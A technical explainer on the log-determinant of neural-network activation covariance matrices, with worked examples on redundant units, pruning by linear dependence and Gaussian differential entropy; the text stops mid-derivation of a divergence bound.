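# The log-determinant of activation covariance as a measure of, and training objective for, information flow in deep networks

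## Layers, activations and the covariance matrix

The log-determinant of activation covariance summarises how freely the outputs of one layer of a neural network vary from input to input. It is computed from the activation covariance matrix, a table of the outputs' variances and covariances, and it falls without limit as any output comes closer to being a fixed combination of the others. Researchers use it to judge how much information a layer passes on. *Unsupervised Learning Through Temporal Smoothing and Entropy Maximization* (Rutquist, 2019) also uses it as a training objective, adjusting a network to increase the log-determinant in every layer.

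### What a layer does

A feedforward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which is the input to the next layer. Each position in a layer's output list is a unit, also called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. A layer with $d$ units therefore produces a vector of $d$ activations per input. The layers before the last one are hidden layers.

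A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}\,x_k + b_j\Big)$$

A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the nonlinear $\phi$, twenty layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

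*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of the artint.info textbook, describes a small network whose inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The output should equal $y$ when $x$ is 1 and $z$ when $x$ is 0. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can compute this function, but two hidden units are enough, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-x)$. The activation of $h_1$ is 1 only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and that of $h_2$ is 1 only when $x$ is 0 and $z$ is 1. The output unit combines the two activations and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, with an error of about 0.7%.

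In practice, the weights are set by training, which starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight and bias, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Each training step moves all of them a little in the opposite direction, and then the gradient is recalculated. Using the whole training set for every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a batch, a small random sample of the examples. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes for high-school students, describes the batch average as a random approximation to the average over all the data.

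This procedure works on any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so a designer can also put a property of a hidden layer's activations into the loss. This can be useful because the correct output does not determine what the hidden layers do. In one training run that artint.info reports, the small network learned its task to within 1%, but one of its hidden units was positive for every input except those with $x=0$ and $z=1$, roughly the reverse of the hand-built $h_2$. Other runs can end in quite different weights.

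### Variance and covariance

Suppose someone runs $n$ inputs through a network and writes down the activations of one layer. The mean of a unit is the average of its $n$ activations, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean. For two units $a$ and $b$, the covariance is the average product of their distances from their means:

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

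The covariance of two units is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the network above, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, but never for the same input. Each has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16, and their covariance is −1/16.

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, treats a covariance of large magnitude as a sign of redundancy. For example, a table that lists the same lengths in metres and in inches needs only one of those columns, because the other can be computed from it. However, covariance measures only linear relations. If one unit has activations −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs and a second unit's activation is always the square of the first's, their covariance is zero even though the first unit determines the second.

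The activation covariance matrix, written $\Sigma$, is the $d$-by-$d$ table of all these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. If $a^{(i)}$ is the activation vector for input $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean vector, then

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{(i)}-\mu\big)\big(a^{(i)}-\mu\big)^{\top}$$

Software often divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, for reasons of statistical estimation. With thousands of inputs the difference is negligible.

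### Three units, one of them superfluous

Here are three units on four inputs, where the activation of $c$ is always the sum of the other two.

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c=a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the means leaves $(1,1,-1,-1)$ for $a$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$ for $b$ and $(2,0,0,-2)$ for $c$. The variances are 1, 1 and 2. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is $(1-1-1+1)/4=0$, and each of them has covariance $(2+0+0+2)/4=1$ with $c$. So

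$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

All three units vary, and $c$ varies the most. The problem appears only in combinations of units. For any three numbers $v=(v_1,v_2,v_3)$ whose squares add up to 1, $v_1a+v_2b+v_3c$ is the position of an activation vector along the direction $v$. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) shows that the variance of this position across inputs is $v^{\top}\Sigma v$.

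An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $\Sigma$ only stretches or shrinks, so that $\Sigma v=\lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has $d$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the data along it. The variance in any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it lies between the smallest and the largest.

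For the example, multiplying out is enough:

$$\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the combination $a+b-c$, which is 0 for every input by construction. The four activation vectors therefore lie in one plane, even though each has three coordinates.

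The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, here 2. The sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance, $3+1+0=4$, which matches the sum of the diagonal, $1+1+2$. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant, $3\cdot1\cdot0=0$. Computing the determinant from the matrix entries also gives $1\cdot(1\cdot2-1\cdot1)-0+1\cdot(0\cdot1-1\cdot1)=0$. A matrix with determinant zero is singular.

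The spread of a cloud of activation vectors can be drawn as an ellipsoid whose half-axes lie along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each as long as the standard deviation in that direction. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. If the cloud is flat in even one direction, the volume and the determinant are zero, however large the total variance is. The covariance matrix of the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the earlier network has eigenvalues 1/4 and 1/8, so their activations have no flat direction and the determinant is 1/32.

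In the example, the next layer loses no information if $c$ is removed, because it can compute $c$ from $a$ and $b$. Whenever $\Sigma$ is singular, at least one unit can be removed without losing information.

Exact zeros are rare in real measurements. Shlens imagines three cameras filming a ball that bounces on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every sample is a list of six numbers, but the ball moves along only one line. With perfect cameras, the six-by-six covariance matrix would have rank 1. Any noise in the cameras adds a little variance in the other five directions and raises the rank to 6. A little noise can therefore change the rank a lot, but it changes the eigenvalues and the determinant only slightly. If the zero in the three-unit example were 0.001, the rank would be 3, but the determinant would be only 0.003 and its natural logarithm about −5.8.

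### The Gram matrix, and what centring changes

The covariance matrix compares units with each other. One can use the same table of activations to compare inputs. The Gram matrix $K$ is $n$-by-$n$, and each entry is the inner product of the activation vectors for two inputs: multiply matching activations and add. Inputs 1 and 2 in the example give $2\cdot2+2\cdot0+4\cdot2=16-4=12$, and the whole matrix is

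$$K=\begin{pmatrix}24&12&12&0\\12&8&4&0\\12&4&8&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 36, 4, 0 and 0. Now compare the matrix of second moments $C$, which follows the recipe for the covariance matrix but skips the subtraction of the means:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&2&3\\3&3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $C$ are 9, 1 and 0. Multiplying the non-zero ones by the number of inputs, 4, gives 36 and 4, which are the non-zero eigenvalues of $K$.

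Let $X$ be the table of activations with one row per input, so that $K=XX^{\top}$ and $C=\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $C$ are always those of $K$ divided by $n$. If $XX^{\top}u=\lambda u$ with $\lambda\neq0$, then multiplying both sides on the left by $X^{\top}$ gives $X^{\top}X(X^{\top}u)=\lambda(X^{\top}u)$. The vector $X^{\top}u$ cannot be zero, because multiplying it by $X$ gives $\lambda u$, so it is an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda/n$. The same argument works in the other direction. The larger matrix has only extra zero eigenvalues, so one can compute the spectrum, the set of eigenvalues, from whichever matrix is smaller.

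The eigenvalues of $K$ don't match those of the covariance matrix $\Sigma=C-\mu\mu^{\top}$ because $\Sigma$ is centred, meaning the mean vector has been subtracted, and $K$ is not. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, works out how centring changes the eigenvalues. Centring the activation vectors before computing the Gram matrix lowers the sum of its eigenvalues by $n\|\mu\|^2$, where $\|\mu\|^2$ is the sum of the squared means. Each new eigenvalue lies between the old eigenvalue of the same rank, counting down from the largest, and the next old one below it. In the example $\|\mu\|^2=1+1+4=6$, so the sum falls by 24, from 40 to 16, and the eigenvalues go from 36, 4, 0, 0 to 12, 4, 0, 0. Only the largest eigenvalue changes, because the mean vector $(1,1,2)$ happens to point along the corresponding eigenvector of $C$. The nonzero eigenvalues of the centred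 Gram matrix, 12 and 4, are now four times the eigenvalues 3 and 1 of $\Sigma$.

The centred version is the right one for finding redundant units. If $c$ were $a+b+1$, the covariance matrix would be unchanged and still singular, but the determinant of $C$ would rise from 0 to 1. The unit $c$ would still be redundant, because the next layer's biases could offset the constant.

When comparing inputs, however, centring always makes the Gram matrix singular, even if the original was not, because the centred activation vectors add up to zero. For example, two inputs with activation vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a Gram matrix with determinant 1. After centring, the vectors become $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the determinant is 0. Work on rank collapse, the tendency of activation vectors for different inputs to become nearly parallel in deep networks, therefore needs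 the uncentred matrix.

Centring also affects how to interpret a spectrum, because a large mean produces a dominant eigenvalue by itself. In the three-unit example, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 90% of the total before centring and 75% after. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) studies the layers of language models through the eigenvalues of the uncentred Gram matrix, and takes a spectrum with a few dominant eigenvalues as evidence that a layer has compressed its input. In a ReLU layer, some of this apparent compression may come only from the mean, since ReLU activations are never negative and their mean is zero only if every unit is always zero.

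A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ computed from a batch of $n$ inputs has rank at most $n-1$, because the centred Gram matrix of those inputs always has at least one zero eigenvalue. One of artint.info's examples is a classifier of handwritten digits with 512 hidden units, trained on batches of 128 images. The hidden layer's covariance matrix from a single batch would have rank at most 127, so at least 385 of its 512 eigenvalues would be zero, and so would its determinant, no matter how varied the units were. A zero determinant therefore indicates redundant units only if there are more inputs than units.

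### From spread to information

Rutquist writes that a higher determinant of a layer's covariance matrix "typically implies that more information is propagated", and he uses a weighted sum of the layers' log-determinants as a training objective. The arithmetic above shows only that a determinant of zero means a flat direction in the cloud of activation vectors, and that a small one means little volume. Whether a layer with twice the volume lets through more information about its input depends on what counts as information. It is also unclear whether training a network to enlarge the determinant in every layer helps it. A crude measure may still be a good training objective, and a measure that works well on ordinary networks may stop working once a network is trained to increase it.

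## What a singular covariance matrix says about redundant units

Rutquist bases his case for the log-determinant on the claim that if a hidden layer's activation covariance matrix is singular, a network with fewer units in that layer can produce exactly the same output. He proves this in four steps.

1. A singular $\Sigma$ has an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue zero, so $\Sigma v=0$.
2. The combination $v_1a_1+\dots+v_da_d$ has variance $v^{\top}\Sigma v=0$, so it takes the same value $q$ on every input.
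3. At least one coefficient $v_i$ is not zero. Dividing by it expresses unit $i$ as a weighted sum of the other units plus a constant:
$$a_i=\frac{q}{v_i}-\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{v_j}{v_i}\,a_j$$
4. A unit in the next layer computes $\sum_j w_ja_j+b$ before it applies its nonlinear function. Substituting for $a_i$ gives the same total with the weights $w_j-w_iv_j/v_i$ on the remaining units and the bias $b+w_iq/v_i$. Nothing after that point changes, so unit $i$ can go.

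Step 4 works only if the layer feeds only the next one, through weighted sums, as in ordinary fully connected and convolutional layers. If several eigenvalues are zero, the procedure can be repeated on the smaller layer until the number of units equals the rank.

In the three-unit example above, $v=(1,1,-1)$ and $q=0$. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights 2, −1 and 3 on $a$, $b$ and $c$, and bias 0.5. Removing $c$ means adding its weight of 3 to the weights on $a$ and $b$, which become 5 and 2. Removing $a$ instead means replacing it with $c-b$, which gives weights of −3 on $b$ and 5 on $c$.

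| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | All units: $2a-b+3c+0.5$ | Without $c$: $5a+2b+0.5$ | Without $a$: $-3b+5c+0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any one of the three units can be removed as redundant, but only one. Without $c$, the covariance matrix of $a$ and $b$ is the identity, which has determinant 1.

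### Units that are almost redundant

Mariet and Sra (2015), in *Diversity Networks*, point out that when there are many more training inputs than units, the activation vectors are probably linearly independent, so a test for exact dependence would keep every unit. A more useful measure is how much of a unit's variance the other units leave unexplained.

Predict unit $i$ by the best weighted sum of the others plus a constant, and let $r_i$ be the variance of the prediction error. Then

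$$r_i=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}},\qquad \det\Sigma=r_i\cdot\det\Sigma_{-i}$$

where $\Sigma_{-i}$ is the covariance matrix of the remaining units. To see why, write the prediction error as a combination $u$ of all the units with $u_i=1$. Its variance is $u^{\top}\Sigma u$. The other coefficients are free, so at the minimum the derivative with respect to each of them is zero. Those derivatives are entries of $2\Sigma u$, which means that $\Sigma u$ is zero everywhere except in position $i$. Call the entry there $r$. Then $u^{\top}\Sigma u=u_ir=r$, so $r$ is the variance we want, and solving for $u$ gives $u_i=r(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$. Since $u_i=1$, the first formula follows. The second is Cramer's rule, by which $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}=\det\Sigma_{-i}/\det\Sigma$. Shah, Olivier and Raj (2020), in *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression*, derive the same result without subtracting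 the means, for predictions that have no constant term.

The log-determinant of a layer's covariance is $\log r_i$ plus the log-determinant without unit $i$, where $r_i$ is the variance of unit $i$ that the other units can't linearly predict. An objective that raises the log-determinant therefore pushes against units being predictable from the rest of the layer. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) credits work from 1992 with the principle that no unit should be predictable from all the others in its layer.

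To make the example almost singular, add 0.1 to $c$ on inputs 1 and 4 and subtract 0.1 on inputs 2 and 3. The disturbance is uncorrelated with $a$ and $b$, so

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det\Sigma=0.01$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is 101, 101 and 100. The residual variance of $c$ given $a$ and $b$ is therefore 1/100 = 0.01, about 0.5% of its variance of 2.01. Multiplying this by the determinant for $a$ and $b$, which is 1, gives $\det \Sigma = 0.01$, so the log-determinant is about −4.6.

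If we now remove $c$ and fold its weight into the others as before, the next layer's total is too high or too low by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 on every input, so the mean squared error is 0.09. In general, the mean squared error is $w_i^2r_i$ summed over the units of the next layer. Deleting $c$ without folding in its weight would leave an error of $3c$, with a mean square of about 54.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, prove the version for any group of removed units $P$ and kept units $S$. The least possible error is

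$$\mathrm{tr}\big(W_P\,\Sigma_{P|S}\,W_P^{\top}\big),\qquad \Sigma_{P|S}=\Sigma_{PP}-\Sigma_{PS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SP}$$

where $W_P$ holds the outgoing weights of the removed units and $\Sigma_{P|S}$ is the covariance matrix of whatever the kept units fail to predict. If the outgoing weights are large, removing an almost predictable unit can still do damage. The determinant ignores those weights altogether. Divide the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, and the network computes exactly what it did before, but the determinant is 100 times smaller. Nor does a small error in the next layer's totals guarantee a small error in the final output, since later layers can amplify it.

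### Hard cases

A ReLU unit is dead if its weighted sum is negative for every input, so its activation is always zero. It contributes a row and a column of zeros to $\Sigma$, so the determinant is zero however much the other units vary. The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero has a non-zero entry only for the dead unit, so that is the only unit we can remove. We can also remove a unit stuck at any other value if we add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases. Mariet and Sra plotted the first 50 units of a layer trained on handwritten digits and found three with activations close to 1 on all ten sample images.

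If one unit duplicates another, either can be removed as long as its outgoing weights are added to the other's. Both have residual variance zero, yet removing both would lose information. Residual variances are valid for only one removal at a time and have to be recomputed after each. Shah and colleagues use duplicates to criticise pruning methods that look for weak units, because two identical units may both have large activations and large effects.

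Any test that compares units in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. For example, if three units have equal variances and their activations always sum to the same total, every pair has an unremarkable correlation of −0.5, but the covariance matrix is singular. Pairwise correlations can be even weaker in larger groups. A unit that is the sum of 25 independent units of equal variance has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a rule that considers merging two units if the cosine similarity of their centred activations, which is their correlation, exceeds a threshold. It then folds one into the other with an offset in the next layer's bias. This is the two-unit case of the proof above, and the rule would miss both of these groups.

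Conversely, a covariance matrix can have full rank even when one unit is redundant. Let $X$ be a standard normal variable and let a layer have the activations $X$ and $X^2$. Their covariance is $E[X^3]=0$ and their variances are 1 and 2, so $\Sigma$ is diagonal with determinant 2. $X$ determines $X^2$, but the best linear prediction of $X^2$ from $X$ is the constant 1, which leaves the full variance of 2 unexplained. The second unit therefore adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the log-determinant, although it adds no information about the input beyond what $X$ provides.

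A unit that computes $X^2$ can be useful even though $X$ determines its value. The next layer can only form weighted sums of its inputs, so it may need $X^2$ and can't recover it from $X$ by changing its weights. A non-singular covariance matrix means that no unit can be removed by folding its outgoing weights into those of the others, but some units may still carry no information that the others lack.

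*λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé et al., 2026) gives an example in which the rank increases from one layer to the next. Let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a layer has activations $(X,0)$, its covariance matrix is singular. If the next layer computes $(X,|X|)$, its covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 2/3 and 2/9. The log-determinant rises from minus infinity to about −1.9, although the second layer cannot contain any information about the input that the first lacks.

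If a batch has no more inputs than the layer has units, the covariance matrix is singular whatever the network computes, as with the 512-unit digit classifier. The proof then holds only for the inputs in that batch. Suppose we had seen only inputs 1 and 2 of the example, where $a$ is 2 both times. We would conclude that $a$ is constant, remove it and raise the next layer's bias by 4. On input 3, where $a$ is 0, the total would then be 8.5 instead of 4.5.

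Units still look more redundant than they are when the inputs only slightly outnumber them. If the activations are Gaussian, the residual variance measured on $n$ inputs with $d$ units averages $(n-d)/n$ of its true value. With 512 units and 1,024 inputs, that average is half the true value.

### Redundancy is not loss

Duplicating every unit in a layer makes the determinant of its covariance matrix zero, but the next layer still receives the same information. Conversely, a layer with a single unit whose activation varies has a nonsingular one-by-one covariance matrix, though it may have discarded nearly everything about the input. Rutquist writes that a singular matrix indicates that information "is not being propagated efficiently", and the proof supports only this claim about efficiency. A layer with a singular covariance matrix has spare capacity, but whether that matters depends on whether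 there was more information to pass on, which can't be determined from $\Sigma$ alone.

The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the set that produced $\Sigma$. Some dependences hold for every input. For example, if the incoming weights and bias of one ReLU unit are twice those of another, its activation is always twice as large. Other dependences hold only on the measured data. A unit that is dead on daytime photographs may respond to night-time ones, and a network without it will then make errors. Zhang and Yang bound the error on new data by twice the unavoidable residual on that data, plus a term that shrinks as the number of measured inputs grows, plus a term for the difference between the old and new means and covariances. Rutquist's own version of the proof uses the expectation over all inputs, but he computes with a batch average instead.

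### Pruning by linear dependence

Pruning removes parts of a trained network so that it takes less computation to run. *LinDeps* (Henry, Deliège et al., 2025) applies the argument above almost directly to convolutional networks, treating each channel, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, as a unit. It passes a batch of images, typically 256, through the network and picks channels one at a time, always taking the one with the largest part that the channels already picked cannot reproduce. It stops when that part falls below a set fraction of the size of the first channel picked. It then removes the remaining channels, adjusts the next layer's weights by least squares, and repeats the process on that layer, with no retraining.

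On VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, a threshold of one millionth removed 24.9% of the network with accuracy unchanged at 93.68%. So exact redundancy, up to rounding, does occur in trained networks, and in quantity. Higher thresholds cost more:

| Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 24.9% | 93.68% |
| 34.9% | 92.65% |
| 40.8% | 91.08% |
| 43.2% | 78.60% |
| 64.2% | 23.2% |

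The error formula leads us to expect the jump between 40.8% and 43.2%, because the threshold does not account for outgoing weights. ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, showed much less redundancy. Another pruning method had already cut its computation by 43% to 77%, and removing dependent channels reduced computation by at most a further 0.17 percentage points.

Most recent work instead chooses which units to remove by some other rule, then uses linear prediction to compensate for their absence. In *GRAIL*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the channels with the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With 65% of each layer gone, accuracy was 17.6%. Folding the removed channels into the remaining ones, with coefficients estimated from 128 unlabelled images, raised it to 84.8%. The same channels are missing in both cases, so the comparison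 isolates the effect of folding. Retraining can make that effect harder to measure. When Shah and colleagues shrank AlexNet's layers in rotation, retraining as they went, they removed 97.3% of its parameters with folding and 99.3% without, for the same loss of about 5.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Yang applied folding to DeiT, a family of transformer image classifiers. In DeiT-Base, each block has a hidden layer of 3,072 units. The layer's effective rank, a smooth count of the directions with appreciable variance, ranged from 136 to 354 across blocks, although covering 95% of the variance took between 336 and 2,037 dimensions. Zhang and Yang removed the half of the units with the least activity and outgoing weight and predicted their activations from the remaining units, using 4,000 unlabelled images and no retraining. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.97% to 84.09% in the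 largest model and from 72.02% to 55.43% in the smallest.

The half of the large model's units that were removed were not necessarily linear combinations of the other half. Zhang and Yang tested this on the second-largest model, DeiT-Large, after also halving part of its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. On new images, the kept units recovered only 47% of what the removed ones had contributed to the next layer, with individual layers ranging from 6% to 77%. Accuracy fell only from 84.58% to 80.34%, even though more than half of the removed units' contribution could not be predicted linearly from the kept units.

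## The log-determinant, generalised variance and differential entropy

If a layer's covariance matrix has determinant zero, the layer contains a unit that the next layer can do without. Most real layers have a determinant slightly above zero. In 1932 the statistician Samuel Wilks defined the determinant of a covariance matrix as a measure of spread and called it the generalised variance. According to the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* (2008), the same paper introduced a test of whether several samples come from one multivariate normal population. Wilks worked out the theory for normal, or Gaussian, data. The information-theoretic interpretation of the log-determinant also assumes Gaussian data, and neural network activations often violate this assumption.

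### A squared volume

Write the centred activations of one unit as a column with one entry per input, and treat the column as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space. The arrows of all $d$ units span a parallelepiped, the many-dimensional version of a parallelogram. If its volume is $V$, then

$$\det\Sigma=\frac{V^2}{n^d}$$

In the three-unit example, the arrows for $a$ and $b$ are $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$. They are perpendicular and each has length 2, so they span a square of area 4, and the determinant for these two units is $4^2/4^2=1$. The arrow for $c=a+b$ lies in the same plane, so the three arrows span no volume. In the almost singular version, where $c$ differs from $a+b$ by 0.1 on every input, its arrow rises 0.2 out of the plane. The volume is $4\times0.2=0.8$, so the determinant is $0.8^2/4^3=0.01$, as found earlier.

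The determinant also measures how spread out the activation vectors are. In a layer with two units, the activation vectors of three randomly drawn inputs form a triangle whose squared area is, on average, 1.5 times the determinant.

### Variances and correlations

The correlation of two units is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. Let $R$ be the matrix of correlations, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of unit $i$. Then

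$$\log\det\Sigma=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\sigma_i^2+\log\det R$$

The first part depends only on how much each unit varies, and the second only on how the units vary together. Some training methods use only the first part, which is called batch-entropy. In the almost singular example, the variances 1, 1 and 2.01 contribute 0.70, and the correlations contribute −5.30.

The second part can never be positive. Removing unit $i$ divides the determinant by its residual variance $r_i$. Removing all the units one by one therefore writes the determinant as a product of residual variances, and none of them exceeds the full variance of its unit. This proves Hadamard's inequality:

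$$\det\Sigma\le\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2$$

The two sides are equal only if all the units are uncorrelated (or if some unit is constant, which makes both sides zero).

For two units with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the determinant of the covariance matrix is $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.19 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.0199 at $\rho = 0.99$. Geometrically, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the units' centred activation vectors, and the determinant is the squared sine of that angle. The angle is about 26 degrees at $\rho = 0.9$ and 8 degrees at $\rho = 0.99$.

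Many weak correlations can lower $\log\det R$ more than one strong correlation. If 100 units all have correlation 0.1 with one another, $\log\det R$ is $99\log0.9+\log10.9\approx-8.0$. If instead only one pair is correlated, with correlation 0.99, it is about $-3.9$.

### Scale and shape

The determinant is a product of eigenvalues, so a large one can make up for a small one. A layer with covariance matrix $\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$ has almost all its variance in one unit, yet its determinant is 1, the same as for two uncorrelated units of variance 1. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees leaves the determinant unchanged but gives both units a variance of about 50 and a correlation of 0.9998. How the log-determinant splits into variance and correlation terms therefore depends on how the units are aligned with the principal axes of the activations.

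*High-Dimensional Variance* (Gundersen, 2023) describes the determinant and the trace (the sum of the variances) as single-number summaries of a covariance matrix that capture different information. The effective rank is a third such summary. One common definition divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all $d$ eigenvalues to get $p_i$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, which is $d$ if the eigenvalues are all equal and close to 1 if one dominates.

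| Layer | Trace | Log-determinant | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated units, variance 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Variances 100 and 0.01, uncorrelated | 100.01 | 0 | 1.001 |
| Two uncorrelated units, variance 4 | 8 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Two units, variance 1, correlation 0.9 | 2 | −1.66 | 1.22 |
| The three units $a$, $b$, $a+b$ | 4 | −∞ | 1.75 |

A direction with almost no variance hardly affects the trace or the effective rank, but it counts as much as any other direction in the log-determinant. Halving an eigenvalue lowers the log-determinant by $\log2\approx0.69$, whether the eigenvalue was 100 or a billionth. For a fixed trace, the log-determinant is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

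If the trace is not constrained, the log-determinant has no upper limit. Multiplying all activations in a layer of $d$ units by $c$ multiplies every eigenvalue by $c^2$ and adds $2d\log c$ to the log-determinant. In a layer of 512 units, doubling every activation adds 710. Raising the correlation between every pair of units from 0 to 0.5, with variances fixed, lowers the log-determinant by only 349. A layer can therefore become far more redundant and still increase its log-determinant if its activations grow enough. As with the rescaled ReLU unit earlier, this growth need not change the network's output.

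In *Improving Pre-trained Self-Supervised Embeddings Through Effective Entropy Maximization*, Chakraborty, LeCun and colleagues (2024) call maximising entropy in an unbounded space meaningless, because the data can spread out without limit. They first map each output into the range from 0 to 1 and maximise entropy there. Maximising the log-determinant needs a similar constraint, either in the units themselves or in a second term of the loss.

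### The entropy of a Gaussian layer

If a random vector $X$ has probability density $f$, its differential entropy is

$$h(X)=-\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a random vector uniformly distributed over a region of volume $V$, the density is $1/V$ and the entropy is $\log V$. Differential entropy is therefore the logarithm of an effective volume. It is negative if that volume is below 1, and it changes with the units used to measure the vector.

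Koliander, Pichler and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables*, call the interpretation of differential entropy $h(X)$ as information content controversial. Rounding gives it a clearer meaning. If we round each of $d$ activations to steps of size $\Delta$, the resulting discrete variable has an ordinary entropy of about $h(X)+d\log(1/\Delta)$ when the steps are small. A negative $h(X)$ only means that the rounded values have less than $d\log(1/\Delta)$ nats of entropy.

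For a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the negative logarithm of the density is

$$-\log f(x)=\frac d2\log(2\pi)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma+\frac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The entropy is the average of this expression. Only the last term varies with $x$, and the average of $(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is the trace of the identity matrix, $d$. So

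$$h(X)=\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma$$

For a fixed number of units, a Gaussian layer's entropy is half its log-determinant plus a constant. Here is what the formula gives for two Gaussian units with variance 1:

| Correlation | Determinant | Log-determinant | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 2.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.66 | 2.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | −3.92 | 0.88 |
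| 0.999 | 0.0020 | −6.22 | −0.27 |

Rounded to steps of 0.01, the uncorrelated pair has an entropy of about $2.84+9.21=12.05$ nats, and the pair with correlation 0.999 about 8.94.

TU Berlin's *Multivariate Differential Entropy* uses the formula to prove Hadamard's inequality a second way. The entropy of a vector is at most the sum of the entropies of its entries, and substituting the Gaussian formula into both sides gives the inequality. For two Gaussian units with correlation $\rho$, the joint entropy is below the sum by $-\frac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is the mutual information between the units (0.83 nats at $\rho = 0.9$). This is different from the information that the units share with the network's input.

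### An upper bound for every other distribution

Now let $f$ be any density with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $g$ be the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far $f$ is from $g$:

$$D(f\,\|\,g)=\int f(x)\log\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx$$

It is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, we have $-D=\int f\log(g/f)\le\int f\,(g/f-1)\le 1-1=0$.

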